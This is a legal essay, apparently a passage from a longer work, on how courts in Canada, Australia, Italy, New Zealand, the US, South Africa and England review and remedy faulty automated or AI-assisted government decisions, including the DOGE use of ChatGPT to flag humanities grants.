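On November 3, 2026, Justice Grant of the same court set aside a decision that had taken away Dezso Horvath's refugee status. Canada had given Horvath, a Hungarian, protection in 2016. The Refugee Protection Division, part of the tribunal that hears refugee claims, cancelled it in December 2024. The Division found that he had concealed a harassment offence in Hungary and that harassment was a "serious non-political crime", which excludes a person from refugee status.

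The adjudicator quoted a Federal Court ruling as stating that Canadian courts had always treated criminal harassment as a serious crime. The decision gave no reference, and the judge found no such statement in his court's rulings. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that the judge would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase of settled law. But this quotation appeared to answer the main question the adjudicator had to decide.

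According to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (2026), the government's lawyer admitted that he had also noticed the error. He put it down to a typo, but the judge did not accept that explanation. Besides the invented quotation, the decision was flawed because the adjudicator had ignored Horvath's actual sentence, reportedly 180 hours of community work. The case went to a different decision-maker.

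The judge did not find that AI had produced the quotation, although generative AI is known for inventing quotations. He wrote that he had no idea where it came from. Horvath's own lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach that he did not believe AI was involved. He suspects that the adjudicator misunderstood the large volume of case law that the government had filed. The tribunal says it directs its members not to use AI when writing decisions.

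Horvath did not need to settle any of this, because anyone with access to a legal database can check a citation, and if the cited source does not exist, the error is in the agency's own reasons. Kémy Adé, whose refusal listed someone else's job duties, could have made a similar argument if IRCC had not reopened her file.

### When nobody made up their mind

In all the Canadian cases, a person had formally made the decision. If no person did, a court may have trouble finding a decision to review, as happened in an Australian taxpayer's case.

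In November 2014 Mr Pintarich owed about $1.16 million in tax, including roughly $335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the tax office to waive the interest. Harwood Andrews' *Automated processes* describes how an officer entered information into a computer template. In December the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum by the end of January, and he paid it. The tax office later said it had never agreed to waive the interest, and waived only part of it.

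Pintarich asked a judge to set aside the partial waiver, arguing that the letter had already granted a full one. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017) and again on appeal, by two judges to one, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) sets out the two-part test that the majority applied. A decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The majority agreed with Pintarich that, on a natural reading, the letter accepted the lump sum in full discharge of his tax and interest. But no official had reached that conclusion, so there had been no decision.

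Justice Kerr dissented. He reasoned that computers now carry out some decisions partly or wholly without human thought, and that the legal idea of a decision has to change to reflect this. He also worried about the effect on people who rely on official letters. His view seems fairer, since the tax office chose the template and was better placed than Pintarich to check what it produced.

Unlike Pintarich, who wanted to keep his letter, most applicants want theirs set aside, and the majority's test has odd results for them. If no official opened Ms Tolley's file, she may never have had a decision. A court would then have nothing to set aside, but it could order the agency to decide her claim, leaving her in about the same position as a remittal would. Someone whose benefit a program had stopped could argue that the stoppage had no legal effect.

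Some statutes let courts review only "decisions", and rights of appeal often depend on a decision too, so an agency could argue that an automated refusal cannot be challenged. Some laws, including Australian social security law, avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Pintarich does not settle how judges would treat a refusal produced without human involvement, because an officer typed in the details for the letter in that case.

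### Italy's teachers

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, put the burden on the government. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. The algorithm sent some teachers to distant provinces, apparently regardless of their preferences and ranking, and they sued.

In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form. People had drafted it, so it had to meet the same standards as any other rule, and judges had to be able to examine it fully. Nobody could explain to the teachers how it had assigned the posts. The Council held that this fault alone was serious enough to invalidate the procedure, so the teachers won without having to show what had gone wrong in the calculation.

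Judgment 8472 of December 2019, on a similar dispute, set out what a lawful system needs. The person affected must be able to learn that an agency used automation and to understand its logic. A human must be able to check the output and confirm or reject it, and the system must not discriminate. The Council also rejected commercial secrecy as a defence, because a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power has to accept the consequences. That rule would have helped the Australian tenant who could not find out how a program calculated rental subsidies.

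A lower court had held that an algorithm could not replace an official's work, but the Council disagreed, even for decisions that involve discretion.

The Italian and Canadian cases differ partly because the judges had different material to review. The Italian algorithm produced the assignments itself, so the judges had no officer's reasons to read and could not understand the decision without understanding the program. A Canadian judge who has the officer's notes can decide the case without understanding the software. The Italian judgments may not help an applicant if an official signed and explained the refusal.

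### Can a court review a printout?

Allan Yorston asked New Zealand's Ministry of Justice for his conviction history in November 2023. Because of a software fault, the report gave each sentencing date as the conviction date too. He sought judicial review, alleging that officials had falsified his record.

The High Court held that it could not review the report because nobody had exercised public power in producing it. The judge described filling it in as "essentially mechanical", a phrase taken from earlier cases about regulators accepting applications for processing, not about software faults.

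In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), the Court of Appeal of New Zealand took a different view. The ministry had adopted the system and was responsible for running it, and police and judges used its data every day, including for sentencing. The court said that producing the reports was an exercise of executive power and "must be amenable to review". It left open how far a court should go in reviewing something mechanical.

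Yorston still lost, because the ministry had corrected the known errors by the time of the High Court hearing and the case was therefore moot, meaning there was no live dispute left to resolve. The judges also found administrative error but no deliberate falsification. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused to hear a further appeal (*Yorston v Attorney-General*, 2026).

Lawyers can still argue about what the case established. *Automation under review* (2026), a note by the law firm Simpson Grierson, says the Court of Appeal did not finally decide whether the reports are reviewable. The Supreme Court later said the Court of Appeal had found that they are. Since the appeal would have failed either way, the statement may not strictly bind other judges, but they are unlikely to ignore it.

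The ministry removed the conviction date column from Yorston's report and promised him a tailor-made report in future. When the High Court heard the case, the ministry was still considering the underlying software fault, which it had described as complex. An agency can therefore end a lawsuit by correcting one person's paperwork, without the court ever examining the system that may be producing the same error for others. The Court of Appeal was concerned that two kinds of report from the same system had contained errors, but the government's lawyer could not explain why, and the judges did not pursue the matter.

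The Court of Appeal did accept that Yorston's lawsuit had led to the corrections, after the ministry and the Privacy Commissioner had both turned down his requests. It also pointed to the route Parliament had provided: a request for correction under the Privacy Act, then a complaint to the commissioner and possibly a case in the Human Rights Review Tribunal.

### What the record leaves out

Haghshenas and Raja failed partly because they lacked evidence about Chinook, and it is hard to see where they could have found it. If IRCC deletes the tool's working material every day, that material is gone before the applicant learns of the refusal. Mehrara's lawyer did not ask for an order to produce it because she thought there would be nothing to produce.

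Justice Battista thought she should have asked regardless. If the agency cannot produce relevant material, the judge can consider that gap when deciding whether the agency has justified its decision. He quoted an appeal judge's warning that officials who improperly withhold what they relied on may make their decisions immune from review. The argument about missing material could become useful to applicants, although it did not help Mehrara.

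An applicant who does ask for documents faces a circular rule. In Canada, the documents that count as relevant depend on what the applicant alleged when starting the case. Mehrara initially alleged that the decision was unreasonable and inadequately explained, and the judge treated Chinook as a side issue. To make it the main issue, she would have had to say what the tool had done to her application, but she wanted the documents in order to find that out.

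The test is stricter for material that the official never had in front of them, which would probably include a tool's design papers and error rates. According to Canadian Lawyer's account of a 2026 appeal ruling, the applicant must allege "maladministration" and give the allegation an "air of reality" with tangible evidence. Any order to produce the material must also be proportionate.

The government has a reasonable case for some of these limits. Justice Battista thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read every passing thought an official had noted down. That argument is convincing for sticky notes but less so for a risk indicator, which brings in information from outside the application that the applicant has had no chance to answer.

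Administrative Law Matters connects the ruling to deliberative secrecy, the rule that usually shields a decision-maker's internal thinking from the courts. But the rule may not protect visa officers. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court case alleges systemic discrimination and stigmatization within Canadian forces* reports that in August 2023 the Federal Court refused to let the government use the rule to withhold parts of immigration records, partly because the decision-maker was not an administrative tribunal.

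Software can also distort a record without anyone deleting anything. When officials have to use a particular program, its fields and menus limit what they can write down. If an officer picks a ready-made reason, the record may show the choice but not the thinking behind it. In New Zealand, one of Yorston's reports had a single column for the "result date". A printout from March 2007 showed the date of a conviction in that column, but printouts made after his sentencing that August showed the date of the sentence instead. He could show the judge the change because he had the old printout.

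Applicants therefore do best with evidence they hold themselves. A full copy of the application, with proof of when they sent it, lets a judge compare what they submitted with the reasons given for the decision. It can also reveal that part of the file never reached the officer. Canadian judges have set decisions aside where an applicant had submitted important evidence and the agency could not show that the officer received it.

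Expert evidence about the tool is less useful. Mehrara filed a 1,105-page affidavit from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies automation. The judge admitted it as background and ignored the parts that argued her case. Administrative Law Matters concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how government uses technology, and recommends access-to-information requests and changes to legislation instead.

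### European rights to an explanation

European Union law gives some applicants a right to find out, before they go to court, how a system worked. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. In *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit check.

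The court held that handing over a formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. An explanation might instead show how different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

An explanation like that would solve Ms Tolley's problem at once by showing that her assets would have been under the limit without the $4,000 car. The right also applies to public agencies, though national law can restrict it. But it covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so an agency will usually resist on that ground if an official signed the refusal, though the court's 2023 ruling on credit scores may limit that argument.

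Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would help with signed refusals. It applies when a public body or company bases a decision on output from a "high-risk" AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those for assessing eligibility for public benefits and for examining visa applications. But a simple program that looks up names in a register might not count as AI under the Act, in which case Ms Tolley could not use Article 86.

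It is unclear when applicants can start relying on Article 86. Under the Act's original timetable, it applies from August 2, 2026. The amendments negotiators agreed in May 2026 postpone the classification rules and main duties for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so an applicant can argue that the right already exists. An agency can answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until a court settles the point, an applicant would be wise to request an explanation under the GDPR as well.

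### Faults, evidence and results

| Fault alleged | Evidence needed | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| The agency used a decision-support tool | Proof that the tool caused a fault in this particular decision | The challenge fails without that proof, as it did for Haghshenas and Raja |
| Stock reasons ignore the applicant's circumstances | The reasons and the application | Set aside and remitted, as for Safarian and Khosravi |
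| The reasons contradict the evidence | The reasons and the application | Set aside and remitted, as for Mehrara |
| The decision relies on an invented court ruling | A search of the case law, and a central role for the ruling | Set aside and remitted, as for Horvath, whose decision had other faults too |
| The official never received important evidence | Proof that the applicant sent it, and its absence from the record | Canadian judges have set decisions aside |
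| The record omits the tool's working material | A link between that material and the error alleged | Failed for Mehrara; may succeed where the tool flagged a risk |
| No official reached a conclusion | Evidence of how the agency produced the letter | In Australia, possibly no decision to set aside, unless a statute treats the output as one |
| Nobody can explain how the algorithm reached its result | The agency's failure to make it intelligible | In Italy, enough to invalidate the procedure |
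| An automated record is wrong | The correct details, preferably with an older copy | In New Zealand, reviewable in principle, but moot once the agency corrects the record |

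## Choosing between sending back, annulling and substituting a decision

A ruling that the agency acted unlawfully does not by itself change anything for the applicant, because the judge still has to choose an order. A court that accepts all of Ms Tolley's arguments about the car could send her claim back, award her the benefit, or leave the refusal in place. Judges have six main options.

| Option | Effect on the first decision | What Ms Tolley gets |
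|---|---|---|
| Set aside and remit | Cancels it | A new decision from the agency |
| Remit without setting aside | Leaves it in force for now | A reconsideration, while the refusal still counts |
| Set aside without remitting | Cancels it | No refusal, but no order for a new decision either |
| Substitute a decision | Replaces it | The court's own answer to her claim |
| Strike down the underlying rule | Depends on the rest of the order | An end to the car match, for her and everyone else |
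| Refuse relief | Leaves it in force | A ruling that she was right, and the same refusal |

### Why the agency usually gets a second try

The American version of the default goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had refused to let a utility company's managers profit from stock they bought while the company was reorganising. It relied on older court rulings about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the commission's order, and it would not uphold the order on grounds the commission had not given, the principle it later applied in *Calcutt*. The commission then issued the same order again, this time relying on its own experience and the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

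*Chenery* restricts what an agency can argue in court, but the agency can still use a better reason afterwards. An American benefits agency could therefore refuse Ms Tolley's claim because of her brother's wages once the judge had sent it back.

Canadian judges follow paragraphs 139 to 142 of *Vavilov*. They usually return the case to the decision-maker with the court's reasons, but may decline to if returning it would prevent a timely and effective resolution in a way no legislature could have intended. They can consider delay, urgency, fairness, cost, the kind of regulatory scheme, and whether the agency has had a genuine opportunity to deal with the issue.

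The point about a genuine opportunity is hard to apply when software made the decision. If no official opened Ms Tolley's file, the agency can argue that none of its staff has considered her claim and that it should have a first proper chance to do so. She can reply that it had that chance and chose to let a program decide. Her argument seems stronger if the agency deliberately set up the system to issue refusals that no official had reviewed, but *Vavilov* concerned a human official's decision and does not settle the question.

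### When only one answer is lawful

If Ms Tolley lives alone, and the papers on file prove that she meets every condition once the car is excluded from the calculation, an official would have nothing left to judge.

American courts need not remand when there is "not the slightest uncertainty" about what the agency would do. The Supreme Court used that phrase in a labour case in 1969 and repeated it in *Calcutt*. For federal Social Security benefits, Congress has expressly allowed courts to reverse a refusal with or without a rehearing. In Canada, *Vavilov* likewise allows a court not to send a case back when one outcome is inevitable and returning it would serve no useful purpose.

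English law is narrower. Under section 31(5A) of the Senior Courts Act, the High Court may substitute its own decision only if three conditions are met:

- a court or tribunal made the original decision;
- the High Court quashed it for an error of law;
- without that error, only one decision was possible.

A benefits agency is not a court or tribunal, so Ms Tolley's case fails the first condition, however clear it is. The judge could still make a mandatory order compelling the agency to award the benefit, because any other decision would be unlawful.

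Before substituting their own decision, South African courts ask first whether they are in as good a position as the official to decide, and then whether the result is a foregone conclusion. They then consider delay, bias and incompetence, and finally whether substitution would be fair to everyone involved. Unlike the English statute, this test covers agencies, and it allows a judge to count an agency's poor record against it.

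The only lawful decision may also be a refusal. Suppose Ms Tolley does live with her brother, and his wages, which she declared on her form, put the household far over the ceiling. A Canadian judge could decline to send the claim back because another refusal was inevitable. An English court must refuse relief under section 31(2A) if the same outcome was "highly likely". An English judge therefore needs less certainty to deny her a remedy than to order the agency to pay her. Refusing relief saves the expense of pointless reruns, but the judge must predict how an official would have assessed evidence that no official has looked at.

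An applicant could argue that a fault in software that decides thousands of claims falls under the rule's exception for exceptional public interest, even if her own claim would have failed anyway.

### Cancelling a decision and stopping there

Alexander Vavilov got his citizenship certificate back when the decision to cancel it was annulled, so he needed no new decision. But annulment alone can leave another applicant with very little.

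In *Durojaye v. Canada (Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2026), which did not involve automation, a border officer refused to postpone Durojaye's removal to Nigeria and failed to assess his evidence about the danger he would face there. The government admitted the error and asked the Federal Court to set the refusal aside without sending the request back. Durojaye objected, but Justice Little agreed with the government. The court had already halted the removal until the case ended, and in the meantime officials had refused Durojaye's separate application to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds, which raised the same danger. The judge saw no useful purpose in reconsidering a year-old request for a delay. Durojaye could make a new request if the government tried to remove him again.

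As a new claimant, Ms Tolley would still need a decision on her claim after an order that only cancelled the refusal. Such an order would suit her only if the agency had already approved a later claim and paid the arrears.

Agencies may also like the order because it can leave some objections undecided. Durojaye raised four, the government conceded two, and the judge did not rule on the others because one error was enough. Durojaye had argued that leaving them unresolved could produce a "revolving door" of requests and refusals. An agency whose software is under challenge could similarly admit that an official overlooked a document, consent to an order, and avoid any ruling on the software.

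### When the fault is a missing step

The agency refused Ms Tolley without first telling her about the car. Remittal suits this kind of fault because the agency can send the missing letter, read her reply and then decide. But courts also consider whether the letter would have made a difference. If the car belongs to somebody else, her reply would have changed the total. If it is hers and she forgot to declare it, an English judge would normally have to refuse relief. American courts must similarly take account of whether an error was prejudicial.

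The test works strangely when the missing step is a human decision. Suppose the statute required an official to decide, but the program sent the refusal by itself. An English judge would have to ask what an official would have done. The agency could argue that its officials nearly always accept the match, so one of them would probably have signed the same refusal. That may well be true, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead them to reject it (automation bias). But on that argument, the less carefully an agency's staff check the software, the more easily the agency can show that leaving them out made no difference. A court could avoid this by asking what an official who did the job properly would have decided.

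### The humanities grants

An order in Ms Tolley's case alone would leave the match running on everyone else's claims. Judges in the United States and South Africa have dealt with faults that affected whole programmes without relying mainly on sending cases back.

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American federal agency, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, directed the process. They gave grant descriptions to the chatbot ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They wanted a yes or no with a very short explanation but never told the chatbot what they meant by DEI, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.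 ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that hoped to create an "inclusive" experience for visitors.

Ascher (2026) overgeneralises in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* by writing that DOGE adopted the chatbot's answers wholesale as the basis for ending all these grants. The court recognised a separate group of grants that DOGE ended without a DEI label, on the theory that DOGE targeted them because the Biden administration had awarded them.

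Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grantees on May 7, 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She found that the terminations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to choose or end the grants. When the government tried to attribute the classifications to ChatGPT, she answered that it was the government's "chosen instrument", as WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports.

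Government lawyers also argued that the court would have to examine each grant to check whether its label was accurate. McMahon agreed that many labels were wrong but considered this irrelevant, because DOGE had ended grants for the viewpoints it believed they expressed. Returning the files to a person for more careful labelling would not have helped, because ending a grant on the basis of its label would have been unlawful even if the label was accurate.

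Her order declared the mass termination unlawful and without legal effect. It permanently barred the government from enforcing the termination or ending the same grants again on the same or substantially similar grounds. The government had to withdraw the termination notices and inform every affected grantee in writing, and it could not redirect the money on the basis of the unlawful terminations. The judge kept the power to enforce the order.

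The judge's ruling could cover all the grantees because she had certified the lawsuit as a class action, in which a few named people sue for everyone in the same position. Certification matters more since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than the people suing need. If Ms Tolley sued alone in an American federal court, she probably couldn't get an injunction protecting all the other claimants.

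The order did not require immediate payment or decide whether any grantee had a contractual right to the money. It also left the NEH free to end a grant later for a lawful reason specific to that grant. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor, had been given $60,000 to work on a book from May 2025 to April 2026. The ruling came a week after that grant period would have ended.

The government appealed on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. ACLS, the scholarly federation that brought one of the two lawsuits, told grantees that the government still had to comply during the appeal and that grantees should file their reinstatement papers by July 13. On August 5 McMahon ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the money for possible legal fees, rather than the 15% the lawyers had asked for. The appeal was still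 pending in late August.

### South Africa's monthly grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020, pays adults with almost no income R370 a month (about $23). The social security agency, SASSA, automatically checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and refuses anyone whose income appears to exceed R624 a month. Gaffley, a legal scholar, explains that the bank check could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money received for someone else. This resembles the fault in Ms Tolley's case, where the software found a real item and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

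New regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only and gave the bank check priority over the databases when their results conflicted. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. The same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350 (later raised to R624), so the drop does not measure the software's errors.

Two campaigning organisations challenged the system on behalf of the public. On January 23, 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for them in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*. His main orders were these:

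- He declared the rules providing for the bank and database checks unconstitutional and invalid.
- He limited "income" to money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, and "financial support" to other regular money that the person has a legal right to receive.
- He added words to the regulations so that people could also apply at SASSA's offices, and deleted the word "not" from a rule that had barred new evidence on appeal.
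- He declared the R370 payment and the R624 limit invalid, and gave the minister four months to produce a plan for raising them.
- He declared SASSA's failure to pay successful applicants unlawful, and gave it four months to produce a plan for ending the delays. Between 10% and 15% of successful applicants were going unpaid each month.
- He struck down a rule that let SASSA withhold payments when funds ran out.

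The judge was willing to rewrite the regulations where a few words would solve the problem, but he did not set a new payment or income limit. Those depended on the budget, and he was reluctant to make the government's choices for it.

He also had a narrower option for the bank check. The organisations had asked, as an alternative, for an order requiring SASSA to report within six months on how it would fix four defects, such as counting transfers within a household twice, and to disregard the check's results until the court was satisfied. SASSA could then have brought back a repaired check, and the order might have been easier to defend against the complaint that the court had removed a safeguard against fraud.

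None of the orders required SASSA to decide past refusals again. SASSA reassesses people every month, so new rules would help them from the next assessment, but someone it had wrongly refused for the previous year would get nothing for that year from this judgment.

The ruling has had little practical effect so far. Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, and Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) explains that the appeal kept his orders from immediately changing the system. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on August 25, 2026, and reserved judgment, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

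At that hearing a government lawyer said the system held about 15 million people, and that replacing the automated process with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could exclude people wrongly, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. That answer is weak because, as Twala recorded, the government had conceded in the High Court that applicants could not submit further evidence on appeal, so someone whose bank deposit was a loan could not send in papers to prove it.

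### Leaving an unlawful decision in force

The fear of paralysis is the main reason for a court to find a decision unlawful but leave it in force while the agency corrects it. Americans call this remand without vacatur. The test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), an appeals case about the fees that the nuclear regulator charged to cover its budget. The regulator had exempted non-profit educational institutions but had not properly explained why a uranium processor with a similar argument had to pay. The judges left the fee rule in place because they thought the regulator might still find a good explanation, and because cancelling the rule would have meant refunding money that it might never recover.

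Under this test, a court weighs two factors. The first is how serious the fault is, particularly how much doubt it creates about whether the agency chose correctly. The second is how disruptive cancelling the decision would be, especially if the agency may later restore it.

If Ms Tolley's were the only refusal affected, she would have a strong case under *Allied-Signal* for cancelling it. A shared name and birthday are weak proof of ownership, so there is serious doubt about the refusal, and cancelling it would cause no disruption. If the agency had used the same match on 200,000 claims, the doubt about each affected refusal would be the same, but cancelling them all would be far more disruptive. An agency's argument for keeping unlawful decisions in force therefore gets stronger as the number of people affected grows.

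Some American judges believe the law does not allow orders that send an unlawful decision back without setting it aside. The federal statute on administrative procedure says that a reviewing court "shall" set aside unlawful agency action, and Judge Raymond Randolph argued in a 1994 case that this leaves courts no choice. Judges who disagree cite courts' traditional discretion over remedies. American courts have used these orders mainly for regulations, where cancellation can leave a whole industry without rules. That justification is weaker for a decision about one person's rent money.

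In 2022, the UK Parliament gave courts in England and Wales comparable powers by adding section 29A to the Senior Courts Act. A judge may delay when a quashing order takes effect or limit its effect on the past. The judge must consider the nature of the fault, the effect on good administration, the interests of people who would benefit from quashing and of those who relied on the decision, and anything the agency has done or promised to do.

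A delayed order would make Ms Tolley wait longer, but once it took effect it would normally cancel the refusal from the beginning. An order limited to the future would be much worse for her, because the law would treat the refusal as valid until the order took effect, and she could lose her claim to the missing months.

### Should the decisions of a large AI system stand?

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that remand without vacatur, which sends decisions back without annulling them, may suit AI systems that handle masses of claims. Annulling every decision such a system made could affect millions of people, including many whose cases did not involve the fault. The agency might be unable to decide all their cases again, which would leave people without a settled decision. Caputo thinks annulment may still be necessary if the system systematically denied benefits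 to eligible people. If the fault is only procedural, he thinks sending the matter back for the agency to correct may be enough.

Caputo's argument is convincing for people whom the system approved. A family that has been living on a benefit for two years should not lose it because a court found a fault in the software. But protecting that family does not require leaving Ms Tolley's refusal in force. A court can usually treat approvals and refusals differently, though Caputo does not explore this in his brief discussion.

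The workload depends on which decisions must be made again. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agency's software decided 200,000 claims, approving 160,000 and refusing 40,000, and that 3,000 of the refusals counted a matched car. If an official needs half an hour for each file, deciding every claim again would take 100,000 hours, or more than 60 people working for a year. Deciding only the refusals again would take 20,000 hours, and deciding only the 3,000 car cases would take 1,500 hours, which is less than a year's work for one person. An agency could therefore reasonably warn of paralysis if it had to redo every claim, but not if it had to redo only the car cases.

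The calculation works because the car match is a separate step that leaves a trace. If a system learned from biased past decisions, the bias might shift every score a little, and nobody could then identify the refusals it caused. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system with its error rates, test results and history of changes, which would let a court estimate how many people a fault had harmed and which groups they belonged to.

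The effect of leaving a decision in force also depends on what the software decided. Cancelling a refusal gives the applicant an open claim but no money, so if the agency reconsiders promptly, it may not matter much whether the refusal stands in the meantime. Cancelling a decision to stop a benefit should restart the payments, and cancelling a debt should stop the agency from collecting it. People in these last two groups lose money every month the decision stays in force, and some may have no savings to live on while they wait.

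Caputo worries that cancellation would leave claimants in limbo. The organisations that won in South Africa's High Court say the government's appeal has also left people in limbo, by keeping the old system running. By the appeal hearing, applicants had been subject for 19 months to checks that a judge had declared unconstitutional. An appeal differs from a deliberate order to leave decisions in force, but both have the same result for a person the software has refused, and both give the agency little reason to hurry.

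Courts can also make orders that fall between cancelling every decision and cancelling none. Caputo recommends targeted injunctions, which could stop debt collection or restart payments while the agency checks its files. If the agency says it cannot tell which refusals the fault affected, a judge could hold it responsible for its poor records by ordering each refusal to lapse on a fixed date unless the agency shows by then that the car match played no part in it.

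## Writing the directions for the new decision

If a court tells an agency only to decide again, the agency controls nearly everything about how the new decision is made. In a visa case, the Federal Court of Australia sent the matter back to the minister for a decision "according to law". Under such an order, the agency that refused Ms Tolley could choose which official decides, or perhaps let the program run again. It could search the same vehicle register and take several months. She could challenge any unlawful step, but usually only afterwards and in a new case.

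Directions let a judge settle such points in advance. In *Minister of Citizenship and Immigration v. Yansane* (2017), Justice de Montigny of the Federal Court of Appeal collected Canadian examples. Judges have set deadlines, limited the new decision to one question, told officials which documents to consider, excluded a piece of evidence and ruled out a particular result. He also urged restraint, because a judge who dictates how to weigh the evidence takes over the agency's job.

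### Mr Armatowicz's third refusal

A Canadian order from January 2026 covers several of these points, although the case was not about an algorithm. Paul Armatowicz, a self-employed man, had applied for two pandemic benefits. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), the national tax authority, decided that he had not earned the required $5,000. He had challenged two earlier refusals, and the government had settled both cases. After the third refusal he went to court again, without a lawyer, and the government conceded that the CRA had not properly explained its decision.

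In *Armatowicz v. Attorney General of Canada* (2026), Armatowicz asked the Federal Court of Canada to order payment. Justice Brouwer declined because he was not convinced that Armatowicz would inevitably qualify. He ordered the Canada Revenue Agency to decide again "as expeditiously as possible, by a different decision-maker", and to give Armatowicz a reasonable opportunity to add submissions and evidence.

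The government wanted the order to cover only the benefit periods the CRA had already ruled on. Armatowicz said the CRA had blocked him from applying for the periods in between, though he had no proof. The judge left those periods open so that Armatowicz could try to prove it to the new officer.

This is a modest order for someone awaiting a fourth decision. It sets no date for that decision and does not require the officer to explain what is wrong with the applicant's invoices, although the government had conceded that the CRA failed to do so. The judge did warn that another unreasonable refusal might justify awarding costs or having the court decide the matter itself.

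He also wrote in his reasons that the new officer would decide "on the basis of the full record", but he left those words out of the formal judgment, the short numbered list of orders at the end.

### Which parts of a judgment bind the agency

Lamine Yansane lost his case because a judge put advice about the new decision in his reasons but not in his formal judgment. Yansane, from Guinea, said that his father had threatened to kill him for wanting to become a Christian. Canadian officials repeatedly refused to protect him from removal. In 2013 Justice Shore set aside one of these refusals and wrote in his reasons that only clear information from the Canadian embassy, or another government source, could contradict Yansane's new evidence. The formal judgment required only a new decision by another officer. That officer did not follow Justice Shore's advice, but interviewed Yansane for nearly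 three hours, concluded that he was not credible and refused him again.

Another judge found this refusal reasonable in itself but set it aside because the officer had ignored Shore's findings. The appeal court disagreed. De Montigny held that only instructions "explicitly stated in the judgment" bind the next decision-maker, who should consider the judge's other comments and recommendations but does not have to follow them.

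Yet de Montigny also held that officials must always comply with the court's reasons and findings. The two statements are consistent if the first concerns a judge's advice and the second concerns what the judge decided. He discussed an earlier case in which a judge had accepted that an applicant was in danger but sent the file back for a new decision on whether his country could protect him. The next officer could not find that there was no danger unless the facts had changed.

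Suppose a judge sets aside Ms Tolley's refusal because a shared name and birthday do not prove that she owns a car. The new official must follow that ruling even if the formal judgment does not repeat it. But if the judge only suggests that the agency phone the vehicle registry, the official may ignore that.

The line is not always this clear. Meurrens Law's *What Happens After a Judicial Review*, a Canadian immigration lawyer's guide, quotes a 2020 ruling that a judge's findings of fact and assessments of evidence bind the official only if the judgment expressly states them as directions. The guide also cites two 2023 cases in which the Federal Court set aside second decisions because tribunals had not followed its rulings.

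A direction can also be too vague to help. Henrick Ouellet, a lieutenant-commander in the Canadian forces, claimed a disability benefit for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. A panel refused the claim because the cause of the disease is unknown. A judge found that the panel had failed to apply legal presumptions in his favour, and sent the claim to a new panel "taking into consideration the reasons" in her decision. The new panel reviewed the medical studies and refused him again. In *Ouellet v. Attorney General of Canada* (2018), the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the second refusal because the new panel had considered the judge's reasons, as she had ordered.

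In a manual page on successful court challenges, IRCC, the immigration department, tells its citizenship staff that the new decision-maker "starts anew" and must follow the directions in the judgment. Staff can ask the department's litigation unit to clarify an order, and IRCC warns that disobeying one could put the minister in contempt of court. The page does not mention remarks in a judge's reasons, so an applicant should ask the judge to put anything important in the formal judgment. The omission may not matter much in Armatowicz's case, because an officer who ignored his earlier papers would probably be acting unreasonably anyway.

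### The official, the file and new evidence

Canadian judges usually order a different officer to make the new decision, one who has no earlier refusal to defend. Canada's visa office in Abu Dhabi gives a returned file to the next officer on a roster who did not make the original decision, according to procedures that Meurrens Law published. But the new officer has to learn the file, and a small office may have nobody else with the right training.

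However, changing the officer does not fix a faulty program, so the new officer may open the same screen and see the same car. The usual wording, "different decision-maker", is also ambiguous if software made the first decision, because it could mean another program. Ms Tolley's order should therefore require an official to decide, although no wording can guarantee that the official will think independently.

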